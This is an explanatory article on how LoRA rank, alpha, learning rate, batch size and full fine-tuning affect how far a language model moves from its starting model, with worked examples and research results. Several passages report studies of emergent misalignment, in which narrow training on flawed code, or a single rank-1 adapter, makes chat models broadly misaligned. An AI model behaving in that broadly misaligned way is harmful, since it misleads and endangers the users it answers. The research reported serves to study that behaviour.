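# How LoRA rank, training length and full fine-tuning change how far a language model moves from its starting point

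## LoRA, full fine-tuning and how distance from the starting model is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, usually on far fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. Suppose a software company has 5,000 support replies in a terse house style, and a chat model whose developer trained it to answer at length, with greetings and warnings. The company wants the model to use the house style instead. The result depends on the examples and on several settings that the engineers choose before training starts. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) lists the choices that make up a recipe: learning rate, batch size, whether to update all the weights or train a small add-on, the number of passes over the data, the optimiser and the data itself. The engineers need to know which of these determine how far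 the model moves from its original behaviour, and how to tell that it has moved.

### Where the old habits come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the developer runs a large amount of general text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant.

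*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage added 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage taught the models to handle long documents. Post-training then used three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and rewards the good ones.

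The company with 5,000 replies will use SFT. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to maximise

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

summed over every token of every example answer. It does so in steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, works out which direction of change in the weights would raise the sum, and moves the weights that way; the learning rate sets the size of the move. One pass over the training set is an epoch. With 5,000 examples and a batch size of 32, an epoch takes about 156 steps.

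Engineers check progress by computing the validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token on examples held out of training. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. Regret is how much worse a model does with a setting borrowed from another model than it would have done with its own best setting.

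### The LoRA update

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is a matrix from the starting model, which is the model before the fine-tuning in question. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r, so the correction can change the matrix's output in at most r independent directions. With r = 1, the adapter adds one fixed pattern to the output, in proportion to how strongly the input matches another fixed pattern.

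Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter trains 4096 × 16 numbers in B and 16 × 4096 in A, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% as many. This total is proportional to the rank.

B starts at zero, so at the first step BA is zero and the adapted model is exactly the starting model. The correction is BA multiplied by α/r, where α is a constant. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses α = 32, so the multiplier is 2 at rank 16 and one half at rank 64. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and at the first step each piece has the same expected update, so dividing by r gives an average whose size does not depend on r. Early in training, runs with different ranks therefore follow almost the same learning curve. Rank limits how many directions the correction can use, but not how far it can go in any of them.

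Hu and colleagues observed that if LoRA covers all the weight matrices and r rises to their full rank, it can represent roughly the same weight changes as full fine-tuning. Which change training finds also depends on settings such as the learning rate, and the two methods need different ones. Thinking Machines found the best learning rate for LoRA to be about 10 times that for full fine-tuning; O'Neill and colleagues found a typical ratio of about 33. A comparison that uses the same learning rate for both methods will probably put one of them at a disadvantage.

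### The prior that new data must shift

The starting model already has a distribution over outputs, and it is natural to call this its prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the word exact for a common form of reinforcement learning, one that rewards good outputs and penalises departure from the starting model. The best possible result of that training is

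π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where x is now a whole output, π₀ is the starting model, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If the starting model gives a long reply 99% and a terse one 1%, the evidence must favour the terse reply by 99 to 1 just to make them equally likely. Had the split been 60 to 40, a factor of 1.5 would do.

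SFT has no such penalty. As Korbak and colleagues note, it minimises a divergence between the training examples and the model, and the starting model does not appear in that objective. The starting model affects the result only because training begins at its weights, runs for a limited number of steps and moves only in the directions the method allows. Learning rate, epochs and rank are therefore the settings to examine, because in SFT they limit how far the model moves, as the penalty does in Korbak's formula.

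A chat model's pretrained prior comes from general text, and the developer's post-training reshapes it into the post-trained prior. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured the difference between the two token by token. ("Base model" often means a model with no post-training, but it can also mean whichever model a team fine-tunes.) They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how its pretrained-only counterpart ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the counterpart's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The largest shifts were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which carry style, caution and refusal.

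These figures understate how much post-training changes a model. At each point, the pretrained-only model was given the chat model's answer so far, and almost any model will continue an answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens. Post-training also changes more than style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained for reasoning and found that SFT had shifted words about what to say as well as how to present it, while reinforcement learning had shifted words tied to calculation and keeping track of constraints. The boundary between training stages has also blurred, since the midtraining data for Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning.

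*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, fine-tuning that weakens the post-trained prior would make the model more likely to take on other characters it learned from text.

### Five measures of movement

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the outputs of two models. For a single next token,

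KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln[π₀(y)/π(y)],

where π is the fine-tuned model and the sum runs over all possible tokens y. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The starting model gives "Thank" 0.9 and "Restart" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or 0.37 nats. With the two models swapped it is 0.51. The order matters, then, and so does the choice of prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the starting model first and average over prompts from the new task, while the penalty in Korbak's formula puts the fine-tuned model first. Numbers from the two conventions are not comparable. A related count looks at how far individual token probabilities shift, and by that count, according to a review of earlier experiments in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), instruction tuning with LoRA moves a model less than full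 fine-tuning does.

Distance can also be measured from the weights instead of the outputs, by subtracting the old weights from the new. The size of the difference is usually a norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In one reinforcement learning comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the total change under LoRA was about a seventh of that under full fine-tuning. The layers that turn tokens into numbers and back did not change under LoRA, because the adapters did not cover them. The difference also has a rank, but its effective rank, which counts the directions that carry most of the change, is more useful. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of small models trained on synthetic facts, found that overwriting one fact by full fine-tuning gave changes with an effective rank under 40 out of a possible 256. This was a poor guide to the adapter rank needed, since a rank-64 adapter could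 overwrite the fact from a single block of layers, whereas a rank-32 adapter generally needed several blocks.

Distance from the starting model can be measured in the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a prompt. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, define drift as the fine-tuned model's average activations minus those of its parent on a fixed set of prompts. Because drift has a direction as well as a size, they could compare it with a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The sign of the result showed whether the model had moved towards misalignment (positive) or away from it (negative).

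Lower scores on old tasks show how much forgetting has occurred as a model moved from its starting point. Forgetting is a loss of performance on abilities that the starting model had and the new data does not train. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measures forgetting in a model trained on code and mathematics by its average score on three benchmarks, which cover the continuation of everyday scenes, school science and the resolution of ambiguous pronouns. This average can miss damage to anything the benchmarks don't test, such as manners or caution.

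Finally, researchers can count how often a particular behaviour occurs. Drake and Eberstadt studied emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, in this case computer code with hidden security flaws. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, sampled 800 answers, and had another model score each one for alignment and coherence. They then calculated the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned. In a 32-billion-parameter chat model, this rate was 3.4% after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Such rates depend on whether the denominator includes incoherent answers. In their replication of an earlier experiment, 4.8% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 6.6% of the coherent ones.

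### When the measures disagree

Suppose that on one kind of request a starting model gives refusal a probability of 0.55 and compliance 0.45. If the software always picks the likelier answer, the model refuses every time. Fine-tuning now swaps the two numbers. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats, which is close to nothing, yet the refusal rate has fallen from 100% to zero. (Had the software sampled at random from the probabilities, the rate would have gone only from 55% to 45%.)

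The weight change behind this can be just as small. The 4096 by 4096 matrix from earlier, with entries of a typical size of 0.02, has a norm of about 82. A rank-1 change with a norm of 0.04 is about 0.05% of that. If these requests have a component of 10 along the input direction that the change responds to, the output moves by 0.4. That is enough for the swap if the output feeds directly into the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The change doesn't affect the output for inputs with no component along that direction, so scores on old tasks can stay the same.

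Something similar happens in real models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses a setup from earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter makes a 14-billion-parameter chat model broadly misaligned. The adapter has a low rank but a large scale, since α is 256 and at rank 1 the formula multiplies BA by 256.

Shenfeld and colleagues found cases of large weight changes without forgetting, and of forgetting after small changes. In a small image-classification experiment, the summed size of the weight changes explained only about a third of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence explained far more, though *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost scores in language models.

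A model's answers can also change without much change in the information its activations contain. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' activations to detect whether a statement was true. The classifiers worked almost perfectly for every model, including several pretrained-only models whose own answers made little use of the information. Post-training fixed those answers. This changed the models' behaviour a great deal, but an engineer who checked only whether the information was present would have seen almost no change.

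### Learning, moving away and replacing

Fine-tuning can teach a model the new task, move it away from the starting model, and make it lose an old behaviour. None of these outcomes guarantees the others, and much of the confusion about fine-tuning comes from treating them as one.

For the software company, the model has learned if validation loss on held-out tickets falls and reviewers accept its replies. It has moved away from its starting point if KL divergence, weight change or drift has grown, whether or not the change is useful to anyone. O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs for their main sweep and excluded 38 because validation loss had not fallen below its value before training. All 38 were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate, and training had moved those models without teaching them the task.

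The new behaviour may replace the old one only on prompts that resemble the training data. The model could then give perfect terse replies to support tickets but still greet and warn everyone who asks about anything else. To check for this, the engineers must count how often the old behaviour appears before and after fine-tuning, on prompts where the starting model reliably showed it, including prompts unlike any of the 5,000 examples. A low validation loss or a large KL divergence is no substitute for that count.

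## How much an adapter of a given rank can learn in theory

Before training starts, the software company has to choose a rank. One way is to ask whether the adapter can store the information in the 5,000 replies. Thinking Machines measures both the adapter's capacity and the training data in bits, and expects LoRA to perform as well as full fine-tuning as long as the capacity is larger.

### Bits in the adapter and bits in the data

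Thinking Machines assumes that an adapter can store 2 bits per trainable parameter. Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, trains about 3 million parameters, so on that assumption it can store about 6 million bits.

Compression gives a count of the bits in the data. A model that gives a token probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes how this works for a whole dataset. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the model. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way before moving on to the next. By the end the receiver has every answer without being sent any weights.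 The length of the message is the total loss over the first epoch, with each answer scored before the model trains on it. That total is therefore an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the dataset.

Thinking Machines puts the usual loss at about 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token. If the company's 5,000 answers average 500 tokens, they contain 2.5 million tokens and at most about 2.5 million bits. By this estimate, a rank-1 adapter can store more than twice that and would reach its capacity at about 12,000 answers.

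The bound is loose, because a model can learn a house style without memorising any tickets. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a cruder but more relevant estimate of how much the model absorbs: the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss on the company's data averages 0.8 bits per token over the epoch and ends at 0.7. The dataset then takes 2 million bits to transmit, but the area above the final loss is only 250,000 bits. The remaining 1.75 million bits are details the model still can't predict, such as order numbers and customers' names.

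We can check the arithmetic against results in *Practical LoRA Research* (2025), a report by Baseten, a company that fine-tunes and hosts models. Baseten trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write clinical notes. With 1,000 examples, every rank did about as well as full fine-tuning. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 did worse than full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above still did about as well.

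A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 2 million parameters, so it should have room for about 4 million bits. Whether the theory predicted Baseten's result depends on the length of the notes, and the report gives two figures. At 1,000 output tokens per example, rank 1 should fill up at 4,000 examples, rank 4 at 16,000 and rank 8 at 32,000, which is close to what happened. At 200 tokens, the figure in Baseten's own capacity calculation, rank 4 should have lasted until about 80,000 examples. The adapters also showed no sharp capacity limit. After 25,000 examples, each doubling of rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009 nats, a gradual improvement that a simple model of fixed capacity does not predict. Baseten also considers the bits-per-token framing misleading, because notes written to a template vary far less than the same number of tokens of mathematical proof.

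### What adapters store in practice

The figure of 2 bits per parameter was measured on whole models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated how much factual information each one retained. They found 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

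Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, made the same measurement on adapters. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If the adapted model could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter and were still improving when training stopped. Two bits per trainable parameter is therefore a reasonable working estimate, though it may be low.

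That figure is an average, and where the parameters are placed matters as well as how many there are. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of nearly equal size on the small model's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and on its MLP layers, which process each position separately. The MLP adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 2.03. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 2.27 bits for the MLP adapter and 0.53 for the attention adapter.

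Storage per parameter also rose with rank in these experiments, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. By contrast, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks could store facts more efficiently per parameter, although they began to fail on smaller datasets. The results probably differ because Tan and colleagues gave every adapter more data than it could hold. When a large adapter has little to store, many of its parameters go unused, which lowers its average storage per parameter.

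Some of what an adapter learns also goes toward overriding the starting model's prior. A pretrained model has learned to predict text, so it assigns random tokens very low probabilities. Before any adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that would take 704 bits under a uniform guess. An adapter had to remove those 364 extra bits before it registered any storage. When Tan and colleagues put adapters on an untrained network of the same shape as their small model, and let training adjust the overall scale of its outputs, most of the adapters stored 2 to 7% more than on the pretrained version. They suggest this may be because the untrained network had no confident predictions to override.

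The cost is modest. It suggests that a strong prior slows an adapter down more than it uses up its space.

An adapter also may not learn everything it has the capacity to store. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues hid 36 random eight-digit numbers in a question-answering dataset and trained a rank-4 adapter on it for three epochs. The numbers contained about 950 bits in total, and an adapter of that size could hold more than 4 million. Yet it stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a number that appeared once, compared with 18.9 bits for one that appeared four times and 23.8 for one that appeared sixteen times. Too little repetition limited what the adapter stored, and a higher rank might have done little to help.

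Even a low loss can hide a failure. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to reproduce passages word for word, and found that the fall in average loss followed a power law,

ΔL = C · rᵃ · ℓ⁻ᵇ + c,

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the passage and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The fit was very close for both of the 8-billion-parameter chat models they used. But some adapters with an average loss near zero got almost none of the tokens right. When software always picks the likeliest token, a correct token with a probability above one half is certain to win, and one below that may lose. A few tokens stayed below one half however high the rank, and one wrong choice early in a passage threw off everything after it.

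The same thing could happen with the company's replies. Suppose the fine-tuned model confidently predicts nearly every token of a terse reply, but still gives "Thank" a probability of 0.6 as the first word. The average loss over 500 tokens would barely rise, but every reply would begin with a greeting.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less room

Thinking Machines makes a separate argument for policy-gradient reinforcement learning. Each answer that the model writes is an episode, and training makes the whole answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for other answers to the same problem. The update has the form

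G = S · advantage,

where S is the direction in weight space that would make that answer more likely. S depends only on the model and on an answer that the model itself wrote. Anything new about which answers are good has to enter through the advantage, a single number. If the grader only marks answers right or wrong, an episode supplies roughly 1 bit, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. In supervised fine-tuning, an answer of 500 tokens can supply about 500 bits.

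In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, which makes about 320,000 episodes and 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can hold almost 20 times as much, so it should do as well as full fine-tuning. Rank 1 did reach the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems, with learning rates swept separately for each method. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improved its mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added.

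The result fits the argument but does not show how much capacity the task needed. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went far below rank 1. Its method trains a few numbers, each of which controls a fixed random mixture of the main directions in the weight matrices. With 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school word problems from 76% to 91%. The training run had 90,000 episodes, so nearly all of the 90,000 bits that the rewards could have supplied were redundant. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

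A good part of the 15-point gain could come from answer format rather than reasoning, because the untrained model scores 88.2% on the same benchmark in another set of the paper's results. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well. All the tests were in mathematics.

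The figure of 1 bit also needs a qualification, because a reward may carry only 1 bit but the answer it reinforces can be much longer. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, to about the same accuracy. The supervised version stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement learning version stored about 57. The model already solved most of the sums, so reinforcement learning largely strengthened correct answers that it was already writing. When they hid random two-digit codes in another dataset, reinforcement learning stored none of them, because the model almost never guessed one. For a code that appeared 64 times, the model made 1,536 attempts and was right at most 10 times.

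Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the starting model's prior more than supervised fine-tuning does. Rewards can reinforce terse replies if a chat model gives one in 100 attempts, but not if it never gives one. Example answers can teach the model things it would never have written, but they also contain far more bits of information. Rank 1's success on mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will be enough for the company's 5,000 replies.

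### A low rank does not mean a short distance

It is tempting to treat rank as a limit on how far a model can move. Any weight change can be broken into independent directions, each with a singular value that gives the size of the change in that direction. The norm from the previous section, also called the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A rank-1 change with a single singular value of 10 has a norm of 10. A rank-1,000 change with a thousand singular values of 0.1 has a norm of

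√(1,000 × 0.1²) = √10 ≈ 3.2.

The rank-1 change is about three times as large. A change whose singular values are all 0.1 would need 10,000 of them to match it, and a 4096 by 4096 matrix has only 4,096. The rank-1 change can multiply one feature of the input by 10 and has no effect on the rest, while the other change multiplies no feature by more than 0.1.

What does limit the distance is the learning rate, the number of steps and α. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each trained number by roughly the learning rate η at each step. After T steps the entries of B, which start at zero, can be no larger than about ηT, and those of A no larger than a₀ + ηT, where a₀ is the largest starting value. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products of such numbers, and the multiplier α/r cancels the r. No entry of the weight change can then exceed about

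α · ηT · (a₀ + ηT),

and the rank has dropped out. With α = 32, a learning rate of 0.0002 and the company's 156 steps, the limit comes to about 0.047 for a matrix of this size, more than twice the typical weight of 0.02. Real runs stay far below it, because successive steps partly cancel. Still, a single epoch at rank 1 could in principle change a matrix by more than its own norm.

### How alpha and the learning rate interact with rank

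The expected first update under α/r is the same at every rank, but only because of how Adam works. Write the correction as (α/r) Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ, where bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢᵀ is the matching row of A. Let G now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradient for bᵢ is (α/r)Gaᵢ. The gradient for aᵢ is (α/r)Gᵀbᵢ, which is zero because B starts at zero, so only B moves. Adam ignores the size of the gradient on this step and keeps its sign, which removes the factor α/r, and each bᵢ becomes −η · sign(Gaᵢ). The whole correction is then

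−αη · (1/r) Σ sign(Gaᵢ)aᵢᵀ.

The first update is a constant times an average over r random rows of A, so a higher rank only makes the average less noisy. Under plain gradient descent, the factor α/r would appear twice, so the first update would shrink as the rank rose.

*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that the multiplier α/r shrinks the correction too much at high ranks, and proposes α/√r instead. Another common choice is to set α = 2r, which fixes α/r at 2. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites experiments in favour of this choice, on the grounds that with a constant α, even a high-rank adapter may settle on a low-rank solution.

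Each convention calls for its own way of adjusting the learning rate. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, work out the rules in a framework they call Maximal-Update Adaptation. The idea is to keep the adapter's effect on a layer's output at a steady size, neither exploding nor fading away as the model or the rank grows. Let n be the width of the layer and m the multiplier. After a few steps, each entry of A has moved by about η in a direction that fits the input, which changes each entry of A times the input by about ηn. The entries of B are about η in size. The output adds up r products of the two and multiplies by m, so it changes by about

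m · r · n · η².

If m is α/r and α is constant, r cancels, and the best learning rate η is the same at every rank. If m is constant, η has to fall in proportion to 1/√r. Chen and colleagues loosely describe this as scaling inversely with rank, but the rule they derive has the square root, so quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate.

| Convention | Multiplier at rank 16 | Multiplier at rank 256 | Best learning rate at rank 256, relative to rank 16 |
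|---|---|---|---|
| α/r, with α = 32 | 2 | 0.125 | the same |
| α/√r, with α = 32 | 8 | 2 | one half |
| α = 2r | 2 | 2 | one quarter |

The derivation assumes a single trainable layer, a single training example and a fixed number of steps, but learning-rate sweeps on real models mostly matched its predictions. With the multiplier at 1/r, the best learning rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two. With a constant multiplier, the best learning rate fell as rank rose, though on one model it was the same for ranks 16 and 64. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse of the usual initialization, with A at zero and B random. With a constant multiplier of 1, the best learning rate was then nearly the same at every rank, and on most models it was close to the best one for full fine-tuning.

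Comparing ranks at one learning rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose an engineer uses α = 2r, tunes the learning rate at rank 16 and then tries rank 256 without changing it. According to this theory, that learning rate is four times too high for rank 256. In the sweeps with a constant multiplier, even twice the best learning rate could make training much worse or cause it to diverge. The engineer might conclude that high ranks are unstable, or that rank 16 was enough for the data.

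The original case for α/√r has a similar weakness. Its main comparison used ranks from 4 to 2,048 and a single learning rate of 0.00005. Higher ranks did little better than lower ones under α/r, but they improved under α/√r. At rank 2,048, however, α/√r is 45 times as large as α/r, so the two runs differed greatly in the size of their updates. The learning rate may have been too low for α/r.

Researchers disagree about whether a larger α can substitute for a higher learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) keeps the multiplier fixed and tunes only the learning rate, citing a theoretical result that the two are equivalent. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that raising α works better for fast, stable training, and recommends α = 256√r, which at rank 8 is 90 times the common choice of α = r.

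According to algebra from Thinking Machines, only two combinations of the settings affect training with Adam. The first is α times the starting scale of A times the learning rate for B, which sets the size of the first updates. The second is the starting scale of A divided by its learning rate, which sets how many steps A takes to move well away from where it began. Raising α tenfold makes the first updates ten times larger. Raising both learning rates tenfold does the same, but also makes A move away ten times sooner. The two changes should therefore have similar effects early in training, but their effects can differ later.

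Tuning may not remove every problem with high ranks. Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that, under one reinforcement learning setup, LoRA was stable at low ranks but failed abruptly as the rank rose. A lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because a high-rank adapter can represent every correction that a low-rank one can. The problem was how training used the extra directions. The failed adapters concentrated their changes in relatively few directions, whereas two adapter designs with a different internal structure spread theirs more widely and stayed stable over a wider range of settings.

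### What capacity leaves open

The company can use bit counts and scaling rules to judge whether an adequate correction exists and whether training is likely to run smoothly, but not to predict which correction training will find. A rank-1 adapter would easily fit either a correction that makes the model terse everywhere or one that makes it terse only on support tickets, because the house style is the same in every example and the model only has to learn it once.

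Neither a higher rank nor full fine-tuning guarantees that the correction will work on prompts outside the training data. This is true even though full fine-tuning, at 2 bits per parameter, has room for 16 billion bits in this model. LoRA leaves whatever produced the greetings in the frozen weights, and the correction only has to outweigh it on the training prompts. Whether it also does so on other prompts depends on whether they activate the same directions.

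## Sweeps of rank against full fine-tuning

A sweep can test whether a low-rank adapter learns as much as full fine-tuning. Engineers train the same model many times on the same data, change one or two settings between runs, and compare the results on held-out examples. The comparison is only fair if each method gets a suitable learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on a classifier for unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each at learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, but both learning rates were four times too high. This lowered full fine-tuning's validation accuracy by 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4 points, which is more than the 2-point gap between their scores.

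### Ranks from 1 to 512

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, sweeping the learning rate separately for every condition. The data came from two public datasets, Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for worked reasoning. Each run made one pass over the data.

The learning rate stayed constant during each run, so the loss at step 1,000 is the loss that a 1,000-step run would have reached. For each rank, Thinking Machines plotted the lowest loss at each step across all learning rates. The curves for high ranks and for full fine-tuning were nearly the same. Both fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered the loss by about the same amount.

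Lower ranks followed this line at first and then fell behind it, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. If rank 4 shows no gap after 100 steps, that is therefore little evidence of how it will do after 10,000 steps.

High-rank LoRA did not match full fine-tuning exactly. On a model with 1 billion parameters, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other. Thinking Machines suggests this may be random variation between datasets.

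Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that the company announced its first product, a service for training LoRA adapters, in the same week as the article. But the models and datasets are public, so other people can repeat the work. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives instructions for doing so and suggests rank 256 for supervised data, though the reproduction it reports covers only reinforcement learning.

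### Which layers the adapter covers

Hu and colleagues recommended putting adapters only on the attention layers, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines found that this works worse than putting them only on the MLP layers, even with a similar number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers (0.24 billion parameters) reached a lower loss than a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapter brought no further improvement, although an earlier paper on QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, had found that adapting both kinds of layer was best.

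The pattern also held for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts used for each token.

Capacity may be part of the reason, since Tan and colleagues found that MLP adapters store more per parameter. It is unlikely to be all of it, because attention-only LoRA also did worse on a small subset of OpenThoughts3. Thinking Machines suggests another explanation, which starts from how training on one token affects the prediction of another. For a small amount of fine-tuning, the effect depends on

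K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to the weights. This dot product is a sum over every trainable weight, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute the most to it. In these models, those are the MLP layers. An adapter that covers them gives roughly the same K as full fine-tuning and so learns in roughly the same way. An attention-only adapter leaves out most of the sum, and a higher rank can't put it back.

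Some of the older evidence that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning may therefore reflect where researchers put the adapters.

### Large batches

LoRA also tolerates large batches less well than full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines tested this on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. With a batch size of 32, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training. With larger batches, the gap persisted and grew with the batch size, and raising the rank made no difference.

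Thinking Machines attributes the gap to LoRA training a product of two matrices. A simplified case shows how this could matter. Suppose the gradient for the full matrix always points the same way, and compare ten steps at some learning rate with a single step at ten times that rate. Full fine-tuning ends up in the same place either way, but LoRA doesn't. Because B starts at zero, A doesn't move on the first step, so it is still random after the single large step. Over ten small steps, A is updated nine times, and each update can turn it towards the inputs that matter for the data. A large batch means fewer steps per epoch, and so fewer of these updates. Every column of B starts at zero whatever the rank, which may be why a higher rank doesn't help.

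*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* also found a penalty for large batches. After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same on school word problems for batch sizes from 16 to 64, but its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 65.3% at 256. The learning rate was 0.00005 throughout, half the best value in the study's main sweep, so some of the fall may come from taking a quarter as many steps as at 64 without making them larger. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) criticizes the many papers that propose improved versions of LoRA, on the grounds that plain LoRA can match or beat these more complex versions once the batch size is well tuned.

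In practice, the penalty is easy to avoid by using small batches. Both methods reached their lowest loss with them in the Thinking Machines experiment, and they need not slow training much. O'Neill and colleagues found that the time for one epoch varied by only about 10% between batch sizes of 8 and 64.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on customer data

O'Neill and colleagues studied a situation close to the software company's. They trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion. The data came from four customers' tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. Every run in the main sweep used 5,000 examples for one epoch. The answers averaged 167 tokens for support and 3,019 for docs, counted with the Qwen3 tokenizer. The LoRA adapters had rank 64 and α = 32 and covered all the linear layers.

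O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models and four datasets at batch sizes of 16 and 64, using the best learning rate for each method. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but the margins were small. LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the starting model. The average gap in loss was 0.008 nats for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.003 for the largest.

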